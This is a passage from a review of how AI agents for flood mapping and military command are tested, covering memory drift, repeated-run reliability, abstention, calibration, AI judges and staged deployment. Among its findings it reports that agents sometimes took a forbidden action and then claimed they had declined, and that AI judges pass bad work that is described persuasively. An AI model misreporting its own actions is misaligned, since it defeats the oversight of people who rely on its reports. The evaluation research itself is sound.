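An agent could limit the damage by noticing that a memory was out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests this ability, and every model scored well below 60% overall in a repeated-run check. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower decay, in which the stored version moves further from the truth as an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes.

### What repeated runs can and cannot establish

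Memory also makes repeated tests less reliable. Testers usually run the same case many times and treat the runs as independent samples, but they aren't independent if the agent remembers earlier runs. Wiping the memory before each run solves this, but then the results only describe a newly deployed agent, before it has built up memories over weeks of use in an operations centre.

Even with a clean memory, an agent can give two planning staffs different plans for the same problem, because a different early choice changes every later step. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran 15 models five times on each task and turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and 24 months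 of new releases brought only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. Some of this variety might still be harmless, since two good sequences can lead to the same answer.

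An agent's total score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are unpredictable, so *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is compatible with these findings. This benchmark for agents that use images and tools repeated its full test three times with two models, and the standard deviations of their success rates were only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. If an agent has an even chance on each of 1,000 tasks, its total score will nearly always land between 47% and 53%, yet nobody can predict whether it will succeed on any particular task. A developer needs the total score to compare two models, but an incident commander has to rely on the agent in a single flood.

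The stable totals are also evidence that whole runs can be independent of one another when they begin from the same reset state, however closely their steps are linked. Testers can therefore measure the variation if they repeat the test often enough. In the review, Richard and colleagues argue that trials are less credibly independent because each step depends on the last, which is right about steps within a run but not necessarily about whole runs. Retained memory is the more serious obstacle because it changes the starting state itself.

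Rabanser and colleagues found more encouraging results for other aspects of reliability. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Most models also handled tool failures well. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, so other designs might behave differently.

A stable process also needs a stable objective. In another of the review's scenarios, an agent coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities during a campaign. The agent may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, but the new priorities look the same either way. Each subordinate level then changes its tasks to match. Researchers have proposed several criteria for telling useful adaptation from drift, but testers have not settled on one.

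### Three valid plans that contradict each other

A planning agent in the review delegates a campaign to three others, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a plan that is valid on its own, but the plans rely on different positions and timings for the same forces. With invented details, the conflict might look like this:

- The supply plan keeps a brigade at the port until Thursday to refuel.
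- The strike plan needs that brigade 80 kilometres inland on Wednesday.
- The collection plan sends aircraft to watch the coast road on Friday, when the brigade is supposed to use it.

Testing the supply agent more thoroughly would not help, because its plan contains no error. The contradiction appears only when the planning agent combines the three plans. In a human headquarters, the officers responsible would have talked to each other, and somebody would probably have asked where the brigade was on Wednesday. The agents replace those conversations, so the headquarters loses a check it may never have written down.

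Conventional testing also includes tests of the connections between components, because combining them can cause faults. Testers work from a fixed specification of the messages that two components can exchange. Agents, however, exchange text that one writes during the operation and the other interprets. A supply agent may handle every test message correctly and still receive a request unlike any of them in a real crisis.

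*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together, as they will be deployed, over many rounds, since some failures take time to emerge. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) also calls for validating the agents' joint trajectory, and argues that tests of single agents cannot generally predict coordination failures.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument with measurements from 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. When agents in a team worked independently, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 as they passed through to the final output. Central coordination, which checked outputs before combining them, limited this to a factor of 4.4. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps had to follow a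 strict order.

But the same study weakens the claim that a team's behavior can't be predicted. Kim and colleagues used measured features of the task and the team to identify the best structure for 87% of the configurations they had held back. Their model was much worse at predicting how well a team would perform, explaining only about 37% of the variation. Such a model would help an engineer choose between designs, but a fielding authority still has to test the assembled team to find out whether the chosen design is good enough.

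Even a test of the whole team can mislead. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared ways for agents to share their failures before there were any failures to share, so the set-ups should have performed alike. But one beat another by 18 percentage points in the first series of 100 customer-service tasks, then trailed it by 3 points in the second series.

The review goes further than the evidence when it relies on this experiment to report that the gains claimed for seven of ten recent coordination designs are smaller than the noise between runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the noise on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and one set of retail tasks. They call the threshold "local, not universal", and their checks with another model and another kind of task confirmed that it doesn't transfer. The seven designs may have produced real gains in their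 original settings, but their developers would have to repeat the comparison there to find out.

### How an agent can pass every test and still be a gamble

When the other assumptions fail, the operator is supposed to catch what the tests missed, but according to the review, testers probably cannot rely on this. An agent that continually proposes new task assignments sets the pace of the work, so the operator has the least time to examine each proposal when operations are most intense. The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when the agent improves and when the operator stops reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why.

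Suppose a navy completes every test its directives require. Each agent meets its pass mark, the connections work, the crew finishes its training, and the configuration record shows no change since approval. The fielding authority still has little reason to expect the same performance next month, because by then the agent will have a different memory and may be using other sources and exchanging text with agents that weren't in the test. The test record would satisfy an auditor because it proves that the tests took place. But the results are evidence of performance at sea only if the agent there still resembles the one tested, and the record doesn't show whether it does.

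This is the review's central finding, and it means that more tests of the same kind will not solve the problem. A hundred more runs with an empty memory would only describe the empty-memory agent more precisely. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented record does not support broad claims such as "this system is safe for command and control." They think testers could still support narrower claims about a defined role if the methods mature and approvals state the conditions under which they lapse.

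### How much weight the review can bear

The review tested no agents. Its conclusions about how agents strain each assumption come mostly from comparing agents' properties with descriptions of test methods, and most of the relevant literature was written before agents were in use. The military scenarios are illustrations and are not based on real incidents. The experiments on memory and repeated runs now directly support two of the inferences, though in civilian tasks such as customer service. There is much less evidence on whether changing objectives cause problems in command and control.

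The review also draws on a narrow set of public, mostly Western sources, so it cannot support conclusions about Chinese or Russian practice, for example. The dozen interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes each, and the researchers chose the participants through personal relationships. The review does not cover civil emergency services, but much of its diagnosis should apply to them, because sorting cases into classes and retesting after a declared change are general methods of software testing.

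Supervision is the largest gap. The review lists it as the eighth assumption but doesn't assess how testers could restore it, because that would require experiments with human operators and a stable baseline for the agent. Nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right.

Richard and colleagues accept that public documents describe only part of what testers do, and that classified programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. They name three candidates: continuous authorisation, which keeps a system's approval under constant review; software pipelines that build in security and repeat tests whenever developers change the code; and the unwritten skill of people who run military test ranges. One interviewee described efforts to log an agent's tool use in detail and check it against rules and risk indicators. Such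 logs are the kind of trajectory evidence that older methods lack.

The reply is reasonable, but some of these practices would help more than others. A pipeline that repeats its tests after each code change would not retest the naval agent, whose memory changes while its code stays the same. Continuous authorisation might catch the change if it monitors the agent's behaviour as well as its security. A skilled range officer would probably notice that the main force had lost its screen, but that knowledge is of limited use to a fielding authority unless the officer writes it down, and an ally who must rely on the same agent may never hear of it. A ministry could answer the review without disclosing how its systems work by showing that it had withdrawn an approval because of a change to an agent's memory alone.

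## What should be measured before deployment?

Even a narrow claim about an agent, such as that it can map passable roads during river floods in one region, depends on properties that a single accuracy score combines. Two agents may both be right 80% of the time, but one fails at random and expresses the same confidence every time, while the other fails only under cloud cover and warns its users. Evaluators can measure these properties separately, mostly with short formulas.

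### Being right every time

Benchmark reports usually give an agent's average success rate. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent gets the same task right in all of k independent runs. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n runs, that contain no failure. Suppose a flood agent maps the same valley correctly in 8 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, and 56 of them avoid both failures. If three shifts each ask for the map, the chance that all three get a correct one is pass^3, which is 56/120, or 47%.

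Cubing the success rate would give 51%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut is too optimistic on average, because the observed rate is uncertain and raising an uncertain number to a power inflates its average. The formula above avoids that bias, but a single estimate can still be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% from the same 8 successes in 10, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 100%, 20%, 2.2% or zero, so evaluators who care about eight successes in a row need far more runs.

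They should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. An agent that always maps half the valleys correctly and always fails on the other half has an average success rate and a pass^3 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of mapping each valley correctly has the same average, but its pass^3 is 12.5%. The first agent is much easier to use safely, provided the agency knows which valleys it maps correctly.

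For this formula to apply, testers must wipe the agent's memory between runs and, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, earlier runs must also leave the test environment unchanged for later ones. To test an agent that has been in service for a month, testers could instead restore a saved copy of its memory before each run.

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for detecting change. Richard and colleagues recommend running the same task many times with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory held fixed, and recording every step. Evaluators then know how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed. If the flood agent consulted the rain gauges in 19 of 20 baseline runs but in only 11 of 20 after a month of use, ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

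Rabanser and colleagues offer formulas for such baselines. They score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the scores over all tasks. The score is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 when it succeeds 8 times in 10. They also compare the mix and order of actions between runs. The agents they tested chose similar kinds of actions each time, but the order varied much more.

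An update can make an agent worse at some tasks even when its average performance improves. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its mean success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, but a unit that relied on one of those tasks would want to know about the drop before accepting the update.

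Testers should vary the test conditions as well as repeat them. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five rewordings of each instruction and divided the success rate on the rewordings by the original rate. Many models remained sensitive to the wording. For satellite work, Angelidis and colleagues want accuracy measured on disasters that the developers held back, not just on unseen images. Two images of the same flood share terrain, season and often a sensor, so if a model trained on one succeeds on the other, that is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next flood.

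### Knowing when not to answer

An agent can look cautious by refusing everything, so testers need tasks that it should do as well as tasks that it should decline. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks built from general agent benchmarks. The second task in each pair is the first with one change that makes it wrong to carry out, such as a contradiction between two records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the first task and declines the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

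The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59% of those they should have declined. They did worst when evidence conflicted, getting an average of 28% of pairs correct. That is a poor result for crisis work, where reports often contradict each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent carried out the critical action and then claimed it hadn't. Each model attempted each task only once, so the study doesn't measure how consistently a model abstains.

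Satellite data makes it easy to write unanswerable questions. Testers can supply an image in which cloud covers the town, or ask the agent to find an object less than a metre wide in an image whose pixels are ten metres across. They can then score the agent on two rates:

- **Precision:** the share of its refusals that were justified.
- **Recall:** the share of unanswerable questions that it refused.

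The abstention F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In GeoBenchX, a mapping benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reanalysed, OpenAI's o4-mini refused about 71 of 79 unsolvable tasks, a recall of 90%. It also refused about 28 of the 123 solvable tasks, so 72% of its refusals were correct (its precision), and its F1 score was about 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model on solvable tasks, refused only 17% of the unsolvable ones.

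How cautious an agent should be depends on the service that uses it. A risk-coverage curve shows the options. Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With invented numbers for 100 stretches of road, three points on the curve might be:

| The agent answers if its confidence is at least | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
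|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 70% | 80 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 50 | 1 | 50% | 2% |

A service that can send a scout to unclassified roads might choose the last row, while one with no scouts might accept more risk because its crews will have to drive those roads anyway.

The curve also shows when an agent answers more questions without becoming more reliable. On UnivEARTH, a set of yes-or-no questions about satellite data, two rounds of self-correction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage from 56% to 91%. Its risk stayed at 28% to 29%, so the number of wrong answers per 100 questions rose from 16 to 26.

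### Whether stated confidence means anything

A confidence threshold works only if the agent's confidence is informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that confidence should predict whether the whole task will succeed rather than whether the next step is correct, because several next steps may be reasonable.

To measure calibration error, evaluators sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its actual success rate:

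calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 50 maps and gets 35 right (70%), then reports 60% confidence on another 50 and gets 30 right (60%). Its confidence is 20 points too high for the first group and matches its accuracy for the second. Each group is half of the maps, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

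Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found much larger errors on 100 programming tasks. Agents reviewed finished solutions written by agents built on the same model and estimated the chance that each was correct. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the solutions were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration on assistant and customer-service tasks, but that result can't replace measuring calibration on another kind of work.

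Evaluations should measure discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that is right 35% of the time and always reports 35% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which maps to check. A coin toss would score 0.5 on discrimination, and Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Statistical rescaling cut the GPT reviewer's calibration error to 0.01, but rescaling cannot improve how the reviewer ranks solutions.

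*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more favorable view of ranking. It treats agents' confidence scores as useful for ordering cases, but not as probabilities until they are recalibrated. An emergency service should test both how well the scores order cases and how accurate they are as probabilities. The Brier score reflects both in one number. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. The agent that always reports 35% would score 0.23.

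An agent must also carry uncertainty into later calculations. If the boundary of a flood is uncertain, the agent's count of the people affected should be a range. Angelidis and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that can expand a flood outline into a wider set of possibly flooded pixels that contains the true extent at a chosen rate. The agent can then use that wider area in its population count. The rate is guaranteed only on average across cases that resemble the calibration data, so the method does not guarantee coverage of any particular flood, least of all an unusual one.

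### Evidence, steps and consequences

An analyst can rely on a map more safely if she can reproduce it. Angelidis and colleagues define evidence validity as:

evidence validity = claims reproduced from their cited evidence / all claims

A reviewer reproduces a claim by rerunning the cited tools on the cited images with the recorded settings and checking whether the result falls within the service's tolerance. If an agent's flood report contains 20 claims, of which 17 pass, one yields a different flooded area and two have no usable citation, its evidence validity is 85%. The service must archive the inputs, because a live traffic feed, for example, will have changed by the time anyone checks.

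A high score does not prove that the report is true. If the agent used a night-time optical image to look for water, rerunning the same analysis may reproduce the same mistake. Nor does the score count evidence that the agent never consulted. Evaluators need a second measure for that, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides one:

check coverage = required checks completed before their deadline / all required checks

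If a route crosses ten bridges and the agent checked eight before proposing it, a ninth afterwards and the tenth never, its coverage is 80%, because only checks made before the proposal count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends reporting coverage separately for each type of check, so that hundreds of easy checks don't hide a type that the agent always skips. Coverage doesn't measure whether the checks were sound.

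Evaluators need to score both an agent's steps and its final answers, because an agent can get either one right without the other. On ThinkGeo, a satellite-image benchmark, GPT-4o chose the right tool in 68% of steps but answered only 10% of the optical-image questions correctly. On the multiple-choice questions of Earth-Bench, LLaMA-4 answered 45% correctly although only 1.3% of its tool settings were right. Models without any tools scored about 37% on those questions, so many of LLaMA-4's correct answers probably depended little on its analysis.

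Scoring a trajectory against a model solution penalises an agent for finding another valid solution. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tested ways of scoring web agents, found that rule-based scoring tends to reject many valid trajectories. Rules that state only what must or must never happen leave the agent more freedom. For a convoy agent, such rules might require it to read the list of road closures before proposing a route, and forbid it to alter the dispatch board. Software can check these rules in the log of the agent's actions, however the agent words its plans, provided the testers have defined which events to record.

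Error counts should reflect consequences. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The weights are 0.25 for low-severity violations, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 20% of tasks therefore scores 0.95, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 5%. For a flood service, 20 misplaced garden fences would count the same as 5 collapsed bridges marked as open. The weights were not designed for emergencies, and a service could weight severe violations more heavily, but with any average, many small improvements can offset a new fatal error.

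Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so any decline is unacceptable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that severity is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A small test will probably contain only harmless failures, so their average severity will look reassuringly low. A service should therefore list in advance the worst errors it could make, test for each one and report each count separately.

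### What twelve satellite and mapping benchmarks measured

Published tests close to crisis work include few of these measures. Angelidis and colleagues re-examined twelve studies from 2024 to 2026 in which agents use tools to analyse satellite images or maps. Only one study repeated its runs, and none measured calibration. Three included unanswerable tasks, and the other nine gave an agent no credit for declining a question.

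The studies' results suggest that finishing a task is weak evidence of having done it properly. In Geo-OLM, a benchmark of 2,000 queries, the rate of completed tasks exceeded the rate of correct tool calls by 8 to 54 percentage points, depending on the software around GPT-4o. In the widest case, the agent completed 79.7% of tasks but made only 25.4% of its tool calls correctly. The two rates count different things, so the gap does not mean that 54% of the completed tasks had wrong results. Some calls marked incorrect may also have belonged to valid alternative solutions, because the reference solutions came partly from another AI model.

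In DORA, a benchmark built on 45 disasters, agents also fell further behind an expert's sequence of tool calls on longer tasks. The table gives the accuracy gap between that sequence and the best of five agents.

| Tool calls in the expert's sequence | Tasks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 |
| 6–7 | 92 | 19 |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 |

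The gap grows overall, with a small dip in the middle. Poor planning explains only part of it. When DORA gave three agents the correct order of tools, the rate at which they followed the expert's sequence exactly rose by 26 to 29 percentage points, but their accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. The most common fault was passing a tool the wrong intermediate result, such as the wrong mask from an earlier step. Trajectory scoring could catch this if it checks each tool's inputs as well as the agent's choice of tool. Even the expert's sequence gave the right answer only 80.5% of the time, so the tools themselves limited accuracy.

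Models that did better on answerable tasks weren't reliably better at declining unanswerable ones. In the three benchmarks that tested both, the rank correlations were −0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. None was statistically significant, but each comparison covered only 8 to 11 models. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so a moderate link could easily go undetected. Liu and colleagues' larger test had a similar result. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Buyers can't assume that a more capable model will also be better at declining unanswerable tasks.

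The meta-analysis covers a selection of studies chosen by Angelidis and colleagues, not the whole field, so "one in twelve" is not an estimate for all such benchmarks. They took their figures from the published papers without rerunning anything, and three of the studies reuse tasks from other benchmarks. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, so some of the accuracy figures are dated. Most of the evidence specific to disasters comes from DORA alone. The finding about missing measures is more reliable than the performance figures because it concerns how researchers designed their tests, which newer models don't change.

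### How many tests a claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that an AI agent's error rate is below 1%, an agency needs 299 independent trials without an error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If even one error occurs, the agency needs considerably more trials to support the same claim.

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
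|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The agency must choose the number of trials before testing begins. If it kept testing after each error until the results looked good enough, it would have more than a 5% chance of approving an agent that misses the limit.

These numbers assume independent trials, which repeated runs on the same flood are not. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

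effective sample size = number of runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

To estimate how many independent trials a set of runs is equivalent to, divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same scenario. Suppose the agency tests 30 floods ten times each and the correlation is 0.5. Its 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent trials. If the runs produce no errors, the agency can claim an error rate below slightly over 5%, rather than the 1% it could claim if all 300 runs were independent.

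Milletarì and Kundu's analysis explains why more repetition can't repair this. The uncertainty of an average score has two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks / M) + (variation between runs of a task / (M × N))

Running an agent more times on the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. If results from repeated runs of the same flood scenario have a correlation of 0.5, 30 scenarios never provide more information than 60 independent trials, however many times the agency runs each one. In a simulated test of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating all 400 results as independent made the margin of error almost three times too small.

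A test without errors can't show the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. The agency has to assume a value or estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did fail. The cautious choice is to treat each flood as a single trial. With 30 floods, the agency can then claim only that the error rate is below about 10%. DORA's 515 tasks have the same problem, since they come from 45 disasters, and tasks from one disaster may share cloud, terrain and missing data.

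Measuring pass^k still requires repeated runs of the same scenario, so an evaluator with a fixed number of test runs has to divide them between repeating scenarios and adding new ones. New scenarios are more useful for bounding the error rate across future floods, while repeats are needed to test whether two shifts will receive the same map. In either case, the results apply only to events like those in the test. If the archive contains no flood in which a dam failed, 299 perfect results don't show how the agent would perform in such a flood.

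### Checking the AI judges

People can't read thousands of trajectories in full, so evaluators often ask another language model to grade them. The grader's errors then become errors in the agent's scores. Richard and colleagues report that *AgentRewardBench* compared 12 AI judges with expert labels on more than 1,300 trajectories and found that none did well on all types of task.

Some of the errors are systematic. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that prefer the longer of two trajectories whether or not the extra steps help, and judges that miss calls to nonexistent tools or wrong values passed to real ones. A judge that misses wrong values could approve an evacuation route that the agent calculated for the wrong town.

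Richard and colleagues cite further experiments in which rewording the grading instructions without altering their meaning changed the judges' verdicts. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%. An agent that does bad work but describes it persuasively might therefore pass, and an adversary who can influence what the agent writes could exploit this.

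The satellite benchmarks show that the choice of judge can change scores substantially. Replacing the judge in OpenEarthAgent raised one model's score by about 15 points without changing the ranking. That would be tolerable for choosing between models but not for deciding whether one meets a fixed threshold. In a MapEval experiment, a judge scored Claude at 55% on unanswerable questions, while people who inspected the answers put the figure at about 80%. The judge was too harsh in this case, so a judge's errors don't always raise an agent's score.

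To validate a judge, evaluators need trajectories that people have graded. They could follow *MM-ToolSandBox*, in which three experts independently labelled 100 trajectories using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. Evaluators can also plant known faults in a correct trajectory, as *BabelJudge* does, to find out which kinds the judge misses.

The most important measure of a judge for approval is the share of faulty trajectories it catches. Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure because it can hide missed faults. If 90 of 100 trajectories are sound, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no faults. If a judge catches only half of the faulty trajectories, 299 clean verdicts support an error rate below 2%, rather than the 1% they would support if it caught them all. A judge that catches all of 60 planted faults may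 still miss up to about 5% of faults of that kind.

Checks that don't rely on a model can do some of the testing. Liu and colleagues combined an AI judge with a search of the log for forbidden actions. In 115 cases, an agent did the wrong thing and then wrote that it had declined. The combined test caught 98 of them. The other 17 involved reports rather than actions, so the log contained no forbidden action to find.

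Answer keys written by people need the same scrutiny. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Many agents looked better calibrated on the remaining tasks, since they no longer lost points for confidence in right answers that the key marked wrong.

Richard and colleagues consider AI judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. A flood agency could use a judge to sort several thousand trajectories and have analysts read the ones it flags. The analysts should also read a random sample of the trajectories it passed, because the passed trajectories will contain any faults the judge cannot detect.

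## How can a test come close to a real crisis?

An emergency service can apply these measures to an agent's answers to prepared questions or to its work during a live flood. Prepared questions are cheap and safe but leave out most of what makes a crisis hard. A test during a live flood includes all those difficulties, but the agent's mistakes can hurt people. Angelidis and colleagues propose moving from prepared questions to live events in five stages. The last column of the table lists what remains unknown after an agent passes each stage.

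| Stage | Setting | Measures | What opens the next stage | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some unanswerable | Accuracy, pass^k, abstention, calibration, cost per correct answer | Stable pass^k, and abstention above the service's threshold | Whether the agent copes with real requests and data |
| Replay | Archived emergencies, with the analysts' maps as the reference | Agreement with those maps, evidence validity, time taken | Results within the service's quality tolerance | Performance in events unlike the archive |
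| Shadow mode | Live emergencies, nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful refusals, analysts' time saved | Good results sustained across types of event | How the agent's advice changes what people do |
| Supervised use | Live emergencies, with normal quality control of every output | Share of outputs rejected, effort to correct them | Few rejections over a set period | Errors that the checkers also miss |
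| Conditional autonomy | Low-consequence tasks only | Continuous monitoring for drift | None: any drift ends the permission | Whether the agent could handle riskier tasks |

The protocol fixes the order of the stages, but the service that will use the agent sets the thresholds. An agent moves up one stage at a time and back down if it fails. The protocol is still a proposal. When Angelidis and colleagues surveyed the field, no agent for satellite data had formally passed even the first gate, and nobody had published a replay or shadow-mode study of one.

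At the benchmark stage, testers run every task five times and add versions of the tasks that cannot be answered from the data. They should test the exact software that the service will use, because the tools and control loop around a model can change its score. On the answerable questions of the mapping benchmark MapEval, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored from 25% to 45% depending on this setup.

A benchmark that supplies the facts with the question is also easier than an emergency. All 11 models tested on MapEval did worse, by an average of 16.5 percentage points, when they had to fetch the facts through map services. Replay also tests whether an agent can find the facts.

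### One flood, replayed

Public archives of past emergencies contain the dated requests, the images available at the time and the maps analysts delivered. Testers can use these records to compare an agent with working professionals without putting anyone at risk.

Suppose a service replays a river flood. At 06:40, a regional agency asked which roads in a valley were passable. With invented details, the service's records contain:

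| Item | Shows conditions at | Reached the service at |
|---|---|---|
| Optical image, almost all cloud | 15:10 the day before | 17:00 the day before |
| Radar image | 05:50 | 08:20 |
| Helicopter photographs | 09:30 | 11:00 |
| Analysts' finished road map | 09:30 | 13:00 |
| Survey of flood damage to roads | The flood's peak | Three weeks later |

The testers set a replay clock and let the agent's tools return only items that had reached the service by then. If they filtered by the middle column instead, an agent working at 07:00 would see a radar image that nobody had until 08:20. With the replay clock, the testers can use one flood to pose both an unanswerable question and an answerable one. At 07:00 the agent can see only cloud and should decline to draw a map, but by 09:00 it has the radar image and should produce one.

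Items with the right date can also contain later knowledge. An archive may hold a reprocessed version of the radar image, gauge readings corrected afterwards, or a road database that already lacks the bridge the flood destroyed. The testers need copies as they stood on the morning of the flood and must replace open web search with saved pages.

Keeping later knowledge out of the model itself is harder. A model that read news reports about this flood during training may know that the mill bridge collapsed, and could mark it as closed without examining the radar image. Testers have several partial defences:

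- **Use recent floods.** The flood should postdate the training data of every model in the agent, including the one that reads images. This leaves few events to choose from, and a later update to a model can bring in newer data.
- **Ask without evidence.** Testers remove all tools and images and ask which roads closed. If the model knows, they drop the flood. If it doesn't, that is only weak reassurance, because the model may still recognise the valley when it sees the map.
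- **Change the ending.** Testers edit the images and records so that the mill bridge stays dry and another bridge floods. An agent that still closes the mill bridge is remembering instead of reading. League and Dawson's AI Napoleon, with his fixed invasion of Russia, would fail this test.

Scoring must also account for what information the agent had at the time. Suppose the analysts marked 60 stretches of road as flooded, but found four of them only in the helicopter photographs. The agent did not have those photographs at 09:00, so the testers compare its map with the other 56. It marks 51 of these and misses five, which is 91% agreement. The later survey shows that four of the five were under water and that the analysts were wrong about the fifth. Under the limit that the flood agency set earlier, a map fails if it shows any flooded road as open, so this map fails despite the high agreement.

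Replay also cannot supply information that an agent requests but nobody collected at the time. How much such gaps matter is partly an empirical question, which OpenAI has studied for chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies, then counted them again in real traffic after the release. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

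The predicted rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and it underestimated one form of cheating by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including its tools. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Their figures describe single chat replies, so they don't apply to flood mapping, but a mapping service should expect the same weakness. Its replay has to reproduce the day's delays, failed queries and missing images as well as the images that arrived.

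### From shadow mode to live use

In shadow mode, the agent works on live emergencies while analysts make their own map without seeing its output. Its data arrive late or broken, as they do for everyone else, and later information can't leak into the test because it doesn't exist yet.

One of the proposed measures, analysts' time saved, is awkward to collect when analysts can't see the agent's map. A service could give the map to an off-duty analyst, time her corrections, and compare that with how long her colleague took to make a map from scratch.

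The larger difficulty is that evidence accumulates slowly. With three large floods a year, the service would need almost 20 years to observe the 59 error-free events needed to support an error rate below 5%. Shadow mode can reveal frequent problems within a season, but the service has to get most of its evidence about rare ones elsewhere.

An agent can affect an emergency even if nobody sees its map. If it orders a satellite image or sends too many queries to a gauge network, it takes capacity from responders. A shadow agent should therefore have read-only access and a limit on how often it can query shared systems.

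At the supervised stage, the agent's maps go through the same quality control as the service's own maps. A falling rejection rate may mean that the agent's maps are improving or that the checkers are looking less closely. The service can test the checkers by occasionally adding a map with a known error to the queue, provided someone is ready to withdraw it before release.

Conditional autonomy covers tasks whose errors do little harm and are quickly noticed. Angelidis and colleagues give cloud screening as an example, but the harm depends on the circumstances. If a half-clouded image is the only one of a valley, discarding it may remove the one clear view of a bridge. The rule that any drift ends the permission also needs a baseline from repeated runs.

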